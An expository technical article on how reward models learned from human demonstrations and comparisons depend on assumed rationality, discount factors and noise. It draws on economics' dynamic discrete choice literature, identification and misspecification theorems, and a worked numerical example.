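# Reporting How Much Learned Reward Models Depend on Their Behavioural Assumptions

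## What a learned reward model assumes about people

A reward model is a function, learned from human behaviour or judgements, that scores outcomes by how much people seem to want them. Engineers learn this function from data because they often cannot write it themselves. A programmer can easily define a win at chess, but nobody has a formula for a clean table or a well-scrambled egg, two examples from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Engineers instead gather evidence of what people want, fit a reward model to it, and train an AI system to score highly on that model.

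The evidence is mostly of two kinds, demonstrations and comparisons. Demonstrations are records of what people do, such as a driver's steering, a physician's treatment decisions, or the trips that Google Maps logs. Researchers call inferring a reward from demonstrations inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a known reward and produces behaviour. Comparisons are people's answers when asked directly which of two things they prefer. Most reward models used to tune chatbots are trained on comparisons.

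Economists have worked on the same inference for decades and call it structural estimation. They estimate preferences from choices to predict what people would do under conditions that have not yet occurred. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of both literatures, gives the example of Danish car taxes. Denmark had taxed new cars heavily for so long, and with so little variation, that past data could not show what a tax cut would do. Economists therefore estimated car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then used those preferences to compute what the same people would do under a lower one.

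Economists and builders of reward models both have to assume how people's wants lead to their choices, and the wants they infer depend partly on that assumption. Economists have developed several ways to report how large this dependence is. Whether builders of reward models can use these methods depends on how similar the two problems are.

### Why a behavioural model is unavoidable

What an observer infers about a person's wants depends on what the observer assumes the person knows. Steinhardt and Evans illustrate this in a post on the AI Alignment Forum with the example of someone who walks to a café and finds that it has already closed. An observer who assumes that the person knew the opening hours will conclude that they wanted a walk, while one who allows that the person may not have known will conclude from the same behaviour that they wanted a drink.

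A behavioural model is the rule that connects a person's rewards to their actions. The modeller always has to assume one, since even "people do whatever is best for them" is a behavioural model, and it makes a strong assumption. The modeller cannot learn the rule from the same record of behaviour, because proofs of non-identification show that the record alone does not separate the rule from the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would settle many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. They conclude that any behavioural model anyone can realistically write down will be somewhat wrong, except perhaps in some very narrow domains. They and others call this error misspecification.

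### Inferring rewards from demonstrations

The standard setting for demonstrations is the Markov decision process, a mathematical description of someone making decisions one after another. It has five parts:

- a set of states s, the situations the person can be in;
- a set of actions a;
- transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), the chance of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s;
- a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s;
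- a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which is the weight on a reward one period later relative to the same reward now.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The person aims for a large discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … With γ = 0.95, a reward ten periods away is worth 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the same reward now. In IRL the modeller usually knows or estimates everything on the list except the reward, and tries to infer the reward from the person's actions.

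A perfect maximiser would do the same thing every time the same state came round. Real people vary, and a model that gives their actual choices a probability of zero cannot fit any data. The usual repair is the logit rule, which machine-learning researchers call softmax. Write Q(s, a) for the total value of taking action a in state s, counting both its immediate reward and the discounted value of what follows. The probability of choosing a is then

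π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over every action a′ available in s. The number β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 the person picks at random; as β grows, the best action takes nearly all the probability. Dividing the probability of one action by that of another and taking logarithms gives a simpler relation:

log [π(a | s) / π(a′ | s)] = β [Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)].

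An observer can estimate the left side, the log-odds, by counting actions. The right side is what the modeller wants to know, multiplied by a number the modeller has usually assumed. The modeller then fits the reward by adjusting it until the observed actions are as probable as possible.

### Inferring rewards from comparisons

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows that the same formula covers both demonstrations and comparisons. It treats every piece of feedback as a noisy choice from a set of options, with probability proportional to exp(β × reward). A demonstration is a choice from all the courses of action the person could have shown, which nobody lists, while a comparison is a choice between two options shown on a screen. Switching a robot off can also be treated this way, as a choice to stop it rather than let it continue.

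With two options A and B the formula shrinks to

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)])),

which is the Bradley–Terry model: the log-odds of preferring A to B equal the difference of their rewards. The coefficient β has vanished only because the modeller has set it to 1 and measures rewards in matching units. Chess ratings work in the same way, with the gap between two players' Elo points standing for the probability that one beats the other.

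Christiano and colleagues brought this method to deep reinforcement learning. They showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which clip was better. They trained a neural network to assign a reward to each moment of a clip so that the summed rewards predicted people's answers. They counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and dropped pairs that the rater could not compare.

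Reward models were later applied to language models, where they score a whole response to a prompt. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), developers still do most preference tuning of language models with Bradley–Terry reward models. For each pair of responses, the training loss is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where r is a response's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. It has no discount factor because the model scores each finished response once. Any weight the rater gave to the later consequences of an answer is already mixed into their choice.

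### Two fields, one model

Dynamic discrete choice is the branch of structural estimation that deals with repeated choices that have future consequences. Economists in this field derive the logit rule independently of robotics. They assume that a person sees both the value Q(s, a) of each action and a private shock ε(a), which is a momentary reason for or against the action that the economist cannot observe. The person always takes the action with the largest total, Q(s, a) + ε(a), but looks erratic to anyone who cannot see the shocks.

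The economists then assume that the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, also called type 1 extreme value, with mean zero and scale 1/β. That choice makes the algebra close. Take β = 1. The probability that every total lies below some number x is a product of terms exp(−exp(−(x − Q(s, a)))), one for each action, and the product collapses to exp(−exp(−x) Σ exp(Q(s, a))). This is another Gumbel distribution, centred on log Σ exp(Q(s, a)) (leaving aside a constant that the mean-zero convention removes). So the value of being in a state, averaged over the shocks, has a closed form, and for general β it is

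V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s, a)), with Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

This pair of equations is the smooth Bellman equation, which defines a state's value in terms of the values of the states that may follow. The resulting choice probabilities are exactly the logit rule. As β grows, the log-sum approaches an ordinary maximum, and the equation approaches the one for a perfect maximiser.

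Entropy-regularised IRL, also called maximum-entropy IRL, derives the same logit rule by assuming that the person chooses probabilities rather than actions and earns a bonus for spreading them out. In each state they pick probabilities q(a) to maximise Σ q(a)Q(s, a) + (1/β)H(q), where the entropy H(q) = −Σ q(a) log q(a) is largest when all actions are equally likely. Setting the derivative to zero gives q(a) proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), which is the logit rule. Substituting these probabilities into the objective gives (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s, a)), which is the economists' V(s).

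Rawat and Rust compare the two derivations and find that they give the same choice probabilities and the same Bellman equation. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives a full proof for β = 1. The same reward and discount factor produce the same distribution over everything an observer could record, so nobody can distinguish the two accounts from a log of states and actions. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) had already discussed the resemblance in a short passage and called for the two communities to read each other's work. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) sets the weight on entropy to 1, the value that matches the economists' shocks.

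The accounts differ in what the randomness means. For the economist, a shock is part of what the person wants at that moment, so an odd-looking choice was still the right one for them. In Bayesian IRL, an older strand, the same randomness is error. Someone who only wants to predict behaviour can ignore this difference, but it matters to anyone building a machine to serve the person, and choice data will not show which interpretation is right.

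Many IRL papers use what Skalse and Abate define as Boltzmann rationality, which applies the logit rule to the Q-values of a perfect maximiser. This describes a person who errs now but values the future as if they will never err again. The smooth Bellman equation instead allows for noisy future choices when it values the future. The equivalence with dynamic discrete choice holds for this second version. The two versions coincide when there is only one choice to make.

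Because of this equivalence, the economists' reporting tools carry over to reward models. Economists often fix some parameters before estimating the rest, frequently at values from earlier publications, and call the fixed ones calibrated. Jørgensen (2020), in *Sensitivity to Calibrated Parameters*, observes that researchers often do not investigate how far their results depend on these values, and that those who do usually re-estimate the model a handful of times. His proposal covers any estimator that matches features of the data to the model's predictions, which includes most estimators in common use. A logit reward model fitted by maximum likelihood is one of these, and its γ and β are calibrated parameters in his sense. However, his formulas assume a single well-defined best fit, which a small reward model with a few weights can have but a large neural network may well lack.

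### Rationality, discounting and noise

Three of the modeller's assumptions matter most here. The first is how rational people are, which covers the value of β and whether it is the same for every person and every kind of choice. Jeon and colleagues justify β as describing a person who settles for an option that is on average within some margin of the best, with a wider margin meaning a lower β. This explains what β represents but doesn't determine its value. The value often makes no difference, because doubling β and halving every reward leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. It matters once something fixes the scale of the rewards, such as an option whose worth is already known.

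Reward models also make assumptions about how people discount the future. Christiano and colleagues did not discount within their clips, and remark in a footnote that this could amount to treating the rater as indifferent to when things happen. That is harmless enough over two seconds, but not over months. Most IRL work assumes exponential discounting, where each further period of delay reduces value by the same proportion. Behavioural research, which Skalse and Abate cite at length, suggests that people are closer to hyperbolic discounters, whose valuations drop steeply at first and then more slowly as the delay grows.

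Steinhardt and Evans simulated a person, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious paper. Working lowers her utility by 1 unit, finishing brings an unknown reward R, and she puts the work off until the last possible day. After she has relaxed for six days, an IRL model that allows for random error but not for hyperbolic discounting assigns a very high probability to R being too small to justify the work, which would mean that Alice does not care about the paper. When she then finishes it, the model's estimate returns roughly to where it began, because the model can explain the whole sequence only by treating her behaviour as very random. A second model, which also allows for hyperbolic discounting, never assigns a high probability to her not caring. This toy case was built to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes occur in practice, but it does show that a wrong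 assumption about discounting can lead a model to overestimate how randomly a person behaves.

The third assumption is about noise, meaning the probability distribution of people's errors. The Gumbel distribution is used largely for convenience. Rawat and Rust call it restrictive and explain that normally distributed shocks, an equally natural choice, have no closed formula and need much more computation. The Gumbel distribution also implies that mistakes almost disappear when one option is much better, which few people would accept if asked directly. At a reward difference of 5, with β = 1, the logit rule gives the worse option less than a 1% chance of being chosen. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, so the worse clip always has at least a 5% chance of being chosen.

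### A running example

All three assumptions are at work in a case small enough to solve by hand. A person chooses repeatedly between an option worth 1 now and an option worth r in ten periods, and picks the delayed one 73.1% of the time. Nothing remains to be decided during the wait, so the delayed option is worth γ¹⁰r today. The observed log-odds are log(0.731/0.269), which is 1, and the logit rule gives

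1 = β(γ¹⁰r − 1), or r = (1 + 1/β) / γ¹⁰.

A modeller who assumes γ = 0.95 and β = 1 finds r = 3.34. Other modellers, looking at the same choices, find these values of r:

| | γ = 0.90 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 8.60 | 5.01 | 3.32 |
| β = 1 | 5.74 | 3.34 | 2.21 |
| β = 2 | 4.30 | 2.51 | 1.66 |

The largest estimate of r is about five times the smallest, but all nine models predict 73.1% exactly. The usual test in machine learning, checking predictions against held-out choices, therefore gives them all the same score. Errors can also cancel. If someone is noisier and more patient than the modeller supposed (β = 0.5, γ = 0.99), r is almost the same as in the central case. Assuming that one answer in ten is random, as Christiano and colleagues did, also changes the estimate, raising r from 3.34 to about 3.57 with γ and β unchanged.

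A different question would separate some of these models. Suppose the wait falls to five periods while β stays at 1. The modeller who assumed γ = 0.95 predicts the person will wait 83% of the time, and the one who assumed γ = 0.90 predicts 92%. So the assumptions can be tested in principle, but only with other kinds of choices, and even those may help less than hoped. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who does something boring for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boredom would predict 99% of the days correctly.

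### Sampling error is a different thing

Estimates also vary because data are limited. If the modeller had watched only 1,000 choices, another 1,000 from the same person would have given a slightly different percentage and r. Statisticians report this variation with a confidence interval. In the example, with γ = 0.95 and β = 1, the 95% interval for r after 1,000 choices runs from about 3.11 to 3.57. After 100,000 choices it runs from 3.32 to 3.36, and its width keeps shrinking towards zero as more data are added.

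Good intervals of this sort for inferred rewards are recent. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, derive them for a wide class of quantities, including how well a person would fare under an alternative policy. Their method allows flexible machine-learning estimates of the reward and the transitions. They explicitly treat the discount factor as known, because learning it from choices would take further assumptions or other data. They also set the noise scale to 1 and assume the softmax rule throughout. Their intervals therefore measure how much the answer would change with a fresh sample while these choices stay fixed.

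Ensembles, a common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, have a similar limitation. Christiano and colleagues trained several copies of their reward network, each on a different random resample of the comparisons, and used disagreement between the copies to estimate uncertainty. Every copy assumed the same choice rule and that people answer at random 10% of the time, so even complete agreement would not have been evidence for either assumption.

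In the running example, the modeller who assumed γ = 0.95 gets an interval of 3.32 to 3.36 from 100,000 choices, while the modeller who assumed γ = 0.90 gets 5.70 to 5.78 from the same data.

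## What proofs show about wrong behavioural assumptions

The two modellers in the running example assume different discount factors, so they would never agree on r, however many choices they recorded. Economists say that the choices do not identify r and γ together, because many pairs of values would fit even unlimited data. Proofs about identification show what no amount of a given kind of data can determine. In other proofs, theorists assume that the behavioural model is wrong and work out how far the inferred reward can be from the true one. Two groups have done this and reached very different conclusions.

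### What choices leave undetermined

Choices alone cannot reveal the discount factor γ. Take β = 1, and suppose an observer knows the exact probability π(a | s) that a person takes each action in each state. The observer proposes the reward r(s, a) = log π(a | s). If every state has a value of zero, then Q(s, a) = log π(a | s), and the value formula gives V(s) = log Σ π(a | s) = log 1 = 0, which matches the assumed values. The logit rule then returns π exactly. None of these steps depends on γ, so this reward fits the behaviour equally well at γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99. Rawat and Rust use this reward as an example of an estimate that fits perfectly but is still wrong. They credit the general result to Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002), among others.

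Knowing γ would not be enough to recover the reward either. Choose any function Φ(s), called a potential, and replace r with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

The person now receives a bonus for entering a state and loses it on leaving. This change, known as potential shaping, lowers every Q(s, a) by Φ(s). All the actions in a state lose the same amount, so the choice probabilities don't change. Magnac and Thesmar proved that any two rewards that produce the same choices, for given transitions and γ, differ in exactly this way. Counting the unknowns shows why. With |S| states and |A| actions, the reward has |S| × |A| unknown values. The probabilities in each state must sum to one, so behaviour supplies only |S| × (|A| − 1) numbers, and the |S| missing numbers are the values of Φ.

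Economists usually fill the gap by assuming they know the reward of one action in each state, the anchor action. Kang gives the proof that this determines all the other rewards if the modeller also knows γ and the transitions, and describes the anchor as a normalisation that does not limit which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a model with a wrong anchor fits past behaviour perfectly but can still mispredict behaviour in new conditions. Both descriptions are accurate, because every choice of anchor value ranks courses of action identically while the transitions and γ stay the same, but the rankings can differ once these change. The warning matters more for engineers, because they build reward models largely for use in new conditions.

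Extra assumptions can make γ recoverable. According to Rawat and Rust, Abbring and Daljord, in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018), showed that choices identify it if people have correct beliefs about the transitions and the reward obeys certain restrictions. The running example shows how a restriction can help. Suppose the delayed prize is worth the same r whether it comes after five periods or ten, and β = 1. Write y₅ and y₁₀ for the log-odds of waiting in the two cases. Then 1 + y₅ = γ⁵r and 1 + y₁₀ = γ¹⁰r, and dividing gives

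γ⁵ = (1 + y₁₀) / (1 + y₅).

If β is also unknown, adding choices at a third delay of fifteen periods is enough to identify γ, because (y₁₅ − y₁₀) / (y₁₀ − y₅) also equals γ⁵. All of this fails if the prize itself gains or loses value over time.

Different data can replace restrictions. Rawat and Rust report that Cao and colleagues (2021) recover the reward, up to a constant, from one person's behaviour in two environments with sufficiently different transitions. They also report that Yao and colleagues (2024) recover both the reward and the discount factor from experts with different planning horizons. Economists are still working on the problem, as in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) and *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice with Backward Autoregressions* (2026).

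Machine-learning researchers have also tried to learn the split between reward and potential instead of assuming it. In adversarial IRL, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, a classifier learns to distinguish an expert's behaviour from a trained policy's, and its score has separate parts for reward and potential. Kang shows that in a deterministic environment even a perfectly trained classifier recovers only log π(a | s), the same uninformative reward as before. The true reward can be separated out only if it depends on the state alone, the environment is deterministic, its states are sufficiently connected, and training reaches its exact optimum.

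### Learning the irrationality as well

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that choosing the simplest pair of behavioural model and reward is not enough to learn both together. In Skalse and Abate's summary, a learner with a bias towards joint simplicity will always face degenerate solutions.

Under the logit rule, for example, changing the sign of β and of every reward also changes the sign of every Q, so the log-odds β[Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)] stay the same. The original account describes a person who usually gets what they want, and the altered one describes a person who wants the opposite and usually chooses badly. The accounts differ by only a couple of minus signs, so a preference for short descriptions gives almost no reason to pick the sensible one. Anybody would still pick it, but on the basis of what they already know about people.

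### Predictions that need less than the full reward

Some predictions are reliable even when the data do not identify the reward. In the running example, suppose the value of the immediate option rises from 1 to 1.5. With β = 1, the log-odds of waiting fall from 1 to 0.5, and the predicted share of people who wait falls to 62%. This prediction is the same for every value of γ, although the estimates of r range from 2.21 to 5.74. If the delayed prize rises by 0.5 instead, the prediction depends on γ. The log-odds rise by 0.5γ¹⁰, so the predicted share is 76%, 79% and 81% for γ = 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99.

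When γ is known, potential shaping suggests a general rule. If a new policy adds a known amount to some rewards and doesn't change the transitions, Φ still has no effect on behaviour, and every reward that fits the old behaviour gives the same prediction. If the transitions change from p₁ to p₂, shaping that had no effect under p₁ leaves a term γ Σ [p₁(s′ | s, a) − p₂(s′ | s, a)] Φ(s′), and predictions can differ. Rawat and Rust credit Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) with showing that important classes of predictions are robust in this way, while others are sensitive to the modeller's restrictions. A modeller can therefore check whether the particular result they need is identified before worrying about whether the whole reward is.

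### Measuring the error in a reward

Identification theorems assume that the behavioural model is correct. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) studied what happens when it is wrong. They treated two rewards as either equivalent or not, which could not separate small errors from large ones, so they introduced a distance between rewards in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024).

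They treat a behavioural model as a function that turns a reward into a policy. The modeller assumes f, while the person actually follows g. The model f is ε-robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

- whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the rewards R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart;
- whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), they are also at most ε apart;
- f can produce every policy that g produces;
- f and g are not the same function.

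The main requirement is that a modeller who interprets behaviour produced by g as if f had produced it always infers a reward function within ε of the true one. The condition on f alone requires the same accuracy when f is the correct model.

Skalse and Abate compare rewards using the STARC distance, because Euclidean distance is a poor measure of how much their preferences differ. It can put R far from 1,000R, which expresses the same preferences, and a tiny reward close to its negative, which expresses the opposite ones. To compute the STARC distance, they consider all the rewards that differ from R by potential shaping, or by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. They treat these rewards as vectors, take the shortest, and divide it by its length. The distance between two rewards is half the Euclidean distance between the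 resulting vectors.

A distance of 0 means two rewards rank all policies identically, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. Rewards with unrelated rankings, whose vectors are at right angles, are about 0.71 apart. A constant reward, which ranks all policies equally, is exactly 0.5 from every reward that does not. The distance also bounds regret, the loss from optimising the wrong reward. Up to a constant factor, the worst-case regret, relative to the gap between the best and worst policies, is small if and only if the distance is small.

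Using this measure, Skalse and Abate show that a logit model is ε-robust to g if and only if people who follow g act just as logit choosers would if their rewards were within ε of the real ones. A model that assumes perfect maximisation is not robust to any misspecification once ε is small enough, except in the most trivial environment, because many rewards that rank policies differently share the same best policy.

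### Why any error in γ removes the guarantee

Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed discount factor differs at all from the true one, the model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. The theorem covers perfect maximisers, Boltzmann-rational choosers and maximum-entropy choosers, in every environment where actions affect what happens next. A modeller who ignored the data and chose a constant reward would never be more than 0.5 from the truth, so no guarantee under a wrong discount factor can be better than that.

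The proof rests on potential shaping. Allow the reward to depend on the next state, and suppose two rewards differ by shaping under γ₁:

R₂ = R₁ + γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

The modeller cannot tell them apart. Rewriting the same expression with γ₂ gives

R₂ = R₁ + [γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′).

The bracketed term is shaping under γ₂, so it does not affect the behaviour of someone with that discount factor. The last term is a real reward for reaching s′. Even if γ₁ − γ₂ is tiny, Φ can be large enough for the last term to outweigh everything in R₁.

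One change to the running example can show this. Suppose waiting may also bring a payoff a after five periods, before the prize r arrives after ten. With β = 1, a modeller who assumes γ = 0.95 needs 0.95⁵a + 0.95¹⁰r = 2 to match the observed choices. The natural solution is a = 0 and r = 3.34. Another is a = −1,000 and r = 1,295.7, which describes a person who goes through something dreadful halfway through the wait to get an enormous prize. Both solutions make waiting worth 2 at γ = 0.95, but at γ = 0.949 waiting is worth 1.98 under the natural solution and −2.06 under the strange one. The predicted share of people who wait is then 73% under the natural solution and less than 5% under the strange one.

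The proof holds for an error of any size in γ, because the discount factor used to judge the reward cannot equal both γ₁ and γ₂ and so must differ from at least one of them. An engineer who correctly infers a reward under one discount factor and then trains an AI system under another can run into the same ambiguity without being wrong about the person.

Errors in the transition model have a similar effect. Suppose the modeller thinks an action succeeds with probability p when the true probability is q. Adding (1 − p)k to the reward for success and subtracting pk from the reward for failure changes the expected reward by zero under p and by (q − p)k under q, and k can be any size. Skalse and Abate prove that here too no guarantee is possible for ε below 0.5, however close p and q are.

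### Small errors in observed behaviour

Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous behavioural model, including the logit rule, can guarantee an error below 1, the largest possible, even if people's behaviour is always close to what the model predicts. This matters even for a correct model, because estimates of behaviour from a limited sample are always slightly wrong.

This happens because a person can be nearly indifferent between two options. If A is worth 0.001 more than B, a person with β = 1 picks A 50.025% of the time, and if A is worth 0.001 less, they pick it 49.975% of the time. The two rewards rank A and B in opposite orders, so their STARC distance is 1, but it would take millions of choices to distinguish them. Requiring rewards to have a minimum length does not help, because a modeller can lengthen any reward by shaping it.

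This result is less alarming than it looks. Someone who barely prefers A loses almost nothing in their own terms when a machine gives them B, but the STARC distance is still large because it rescales every reward to the same length. The theorem also does not apply if the modeller is allowed to exclude people whose rewards are still tiny after the effects of shaping are removed.

### Why a wrong β can be harmless

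Skalse and Abate show that the logit model is robust to any wrong positive value of β under the STARC measure, even at ε = 0. A wrong β only rescales the inferred rewards, so their ranking of policies stays the same.

The theorem holds in the running example. Waiting is worth γ¹⁰r = 1 + 1/β today, which is more than 1 for every positive β, so all the modellers agree that the person prefers to wait, but they disagree about how much. The value of waiting is 3 if β = 0.5, 2 if β = 1, and 1.5 if β = 2. Suppose a machine must choose for this person between waiting and a new option known to be worth 1.8 today. A modeller who assumed β = 1 would have it wait, and one who assumed β = 2 would have it take the new option.

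The difference arises because the modeller has fixed the immediate option at 1 and cannot rescale it, so β determines how many of those units separate the two options. The theorem guarantees the ranking of policies in the environment where the modeller watched the person. It does not guarantee the size of r, or comparisons with things whose value comes from elsewhere, such as money. With a fixed unit, the modeller can also correct β by working it out from choices between two options of known value. If the person picks an option worth 2 over one worth 1 on 73.1% of occasions, then β is 1.

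### A more hopeful theorem

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether better behavioural models reliably lead to better rewards. They describe the reward by a list of parameters θ and suppose the modeller picks the θ that makes the data most probable. They measure the error in the behavioural model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(true probability / assumed probability) over the actions people take. It is measured in nats and is zero when the assumed probabilities match the true ones.

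Hong and colleagues begin with a negative result. For any environment with continuous actions, any dataset and any assumed model, there is a person whose behaviour is within an arbitrarily small divergence of the model but whose true parameters are far from the inferred ones, with a squared error of more than half the largest possible value. To construct this person, they sharply raise the probability of actions in tiny intervals around the recorded ones, and only at the true reward. The intervals contain all the data but are so narrow that the divergence barely changes. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist, since the bias would have to match the exact actions that happened to be recorded.

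Their positive result assumes strong log-concavity: as θ varies, the log-probability of each action curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c > 0. Under that assumption, and averaged over datasets,

squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence.

The fitted θ gives the assumed model its highest average log-likelihood. The average is lower at the true θ, and because of the curvature the drop is at least c/2 times the squared error. The drop also cannot exceed the KL divergence, since no model predicts people's choices better on average than their true probabilities do. The squared error is therefore at most 2/c times the divergence, so halving the divergence lowers the bound on the error itself by only about 29%.

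In the running example, suppose the true values are γ = 0.95 and r = 3.34, but the modeller assumes γ = 0.90. At the true r, the assumed model predicts that the person waits 54% of the time instead of 73%, a divergence of 0.076 nats. If the modeller knows that r lies between 0 and 10, c is about 0.0024. The bound on the squared error is then 63, so r could be off by as much as about 8. The actual error is 2.4, so the bound holds but is loose, mainly because c has to cover the whole range of r, and choices carry little information about r when it is large.

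Strong log-concavity can also fail in simple cases. Hong and colleagues give an example on a 3 × 3 grid where moving up is the best action when θ is low or high, but not in between. They warn that anyone who relies on the bound when its conditions do not hold could unknowingly make a catastrophically bad inference.

### What the bound for discounting is worth

Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that comes from a wrong discount factor. With |A| actions and rewards no larger than R in size, it is at most

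2|A|R |γ₁ − γ₂| / [(1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)].

For four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.90, this gives 2 × 4 × 0.05 / (0.05 × 0.10) = 80 nats.

The 80-nat bound is too large to be useful, because even someone who acted with no regard for the model would stay within it. If the modeller assumes γ = 0.95, the values of two actions in the same state can differ by at most 2 / (1 − 0.95) = 40. The logit rule then gives every action a probability of at least 1 / (1 + 3e⁴⁰), so the divergence cannot exceed about 41 nats. If the modeller assumes γ = 0.90, the limit is about 21 nats.

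A lemma in Kang's note shows that the log-sum in the value formula never changes by more than the largest change among its inputs. Using this in place of a looser step in the original proof removes the factor of four and tightens the bound to 20 nats. At that divergence, the assumed model would typically give people's actions about 500 million times less probability than they really have. In the running example, with two options and a largest reward of 3.34, the original formula gives a bound of 134 nats, while the actual divergence is 0.076 nats.

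The form of the bound is more informative than its size. The bound shrinks to zero as the two discount factors approach each other, so under these assumptions a small enough error in γ cannot produce a large error in the reward. For a fixed gap between the discount factors, the bound grows quickly as both approach 1. With four actions and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99, it is 400 nats. To guarantee a divergence below 0.1 nats near γ = 0.95, a modeller would have to know γ to within about 0.00003.

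### Reconciling the theorems

Skalse and Abate conclude that IRL is highly sensitive to misspecification, while Hong and colleagues conclude that better behavioural models give better rewards. The theorems are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume strong log-concavity, which excludes the rewards used in Skalse and Abate's proof about γ. Suppose two different values of θ produced the same choice probabilities. Strong log-concavity would make every action more probable at their midpoint than at either value, so the probabilities there would sum to more than one. Therefore, no two values of θ can produce the same behaviour, which rules out potential shaping.

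Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which most real problems lack, and they call the assumption of strong log-concavity opaque. Hong and colleagues accept that the uniqueness assumption is strong, and say they made it to study misspecification separately from identification. Misspecification and identification are hard to separate when the error is in the discount factor γ, because ambiguity that is harmless under one discount factor becomes a difference in preferences under another.

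The groups also measure error differently. Hong and colleagues use Euclidean distance between parameters, which can be small even when two rewards lead to opposite actions. They considered measuring how well a machine would perform with the inferred reward, but noted that some environments amplify any small disagreement, so no bound is possible without knowing where the machine will operate. They mention a similar split in Bayesian statistics. Owhadi and colleagues (2015) found that two similar models can lead to opposite conclusions, while Sprungk (2020) proved stability using a different distance between models.

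Skalse and Abate require a guarantee for every reward in the class, so a single counterexample, however unusual, rules it out. Hong and colleagues instead average over datasets and the states people visit, and they report that the error shrank as the divergence did in their simulations and in a small test with human players. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their results might not hold for a narrower class of rewards, and they suggest looking for guarantees that hold with high probability.

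An anchor action is one way to narrow the class. Write a(s) for the anchor in state s, with its reward set to zero, and take β = 1. Kang's proof finds the state values by solving

V(s) = γ Σ p(s′ | s, a(s)) V(s′) − log π(a(s) | s).

These are linear equations whose solution varies smoothly with γ, and so do the rewards computed from it. The original running example has a similar restriction, because it allows no payoff during the wait. Under that restriction, lowering γ from 0.95 to 0.949 raises r only from 3.34 to 3.38. But the restriction has to be true, and choices from one environment cannot confirm it.

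The theorems therefore support different conclusions for different reward models. If a model has a few parameters and restrictions that its builders can defend, its reward depends on the discount factor γ by a finite amount, which the builders can calculate. Fitting the observed choices guarantees nothing about how a reward will rank policies under a slightly different γ if the model is a flexible network that can assign any reward to any state and action.

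### Discounting that is not exponential

In all these results about γ, both the modeller and the person discount exponentially. In 2024, Skalse and Abate left open whether hyperbolic discounting leads to a similar theorem. In economics, *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) studies identification for people who give extra weight to the present.

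The running example shows how a wrong discounting model can affect a single choice. Suppose the person discounts hyperbolically, with a standard weight of 1/(1 + kt) on a reward t periods away. Setting k = 0.067 makes the weight at ten periods 0.599, the same as 0.95¹⁰. The weight at five periods is then 0.749, while the exponential model gives 0.774. If the only payoff comes after ten periods, the two models agree and the mistake does no harm. With the strange reward of −1,000 after five periods and 1,295.7 after ten, waiting is worth 2 to the exponential discounter and about 27 to the hyperbolic one. A general theorem would also have to cover people who change their minds, since a hyperbolic discounter may abandon a plan when a tempting alternative gets close.

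## Local sensitivity measures

The simplest way to calculate how much a fitted reward depends on an assumption is to take the reward's derivative with respect to that assumption. Economists call this local sensitivity because it applies only near the assumptions the modeller used.

The running example has a formula for the estimate, r = (1 + 1/β)/γ¹⁰, so ordinary calculus is enough. At γ = 0.95 and β = 1,

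∂r/∂γ = −10r/γ = −35.2, and ∂r/∂β = −1/(β²γ¹⁰) = −1.67.

Economists often report elasticities instead, the percentage changes in the estimate for a 1% change in each assumption. The elasticity of r is −10 with respect to γ and −0.5 with respect to β.

A reader who thinks γ is 0.90 can use the derivative to predict r without seeing the data: 3.34 + 0.05 × 35.2 = 5.10. The exact value is 5.74, so the predicted change is about three quarters of the actual change. For a smaller change, to γ = 0.949, the predicted and exact values differ by less than 0.001.

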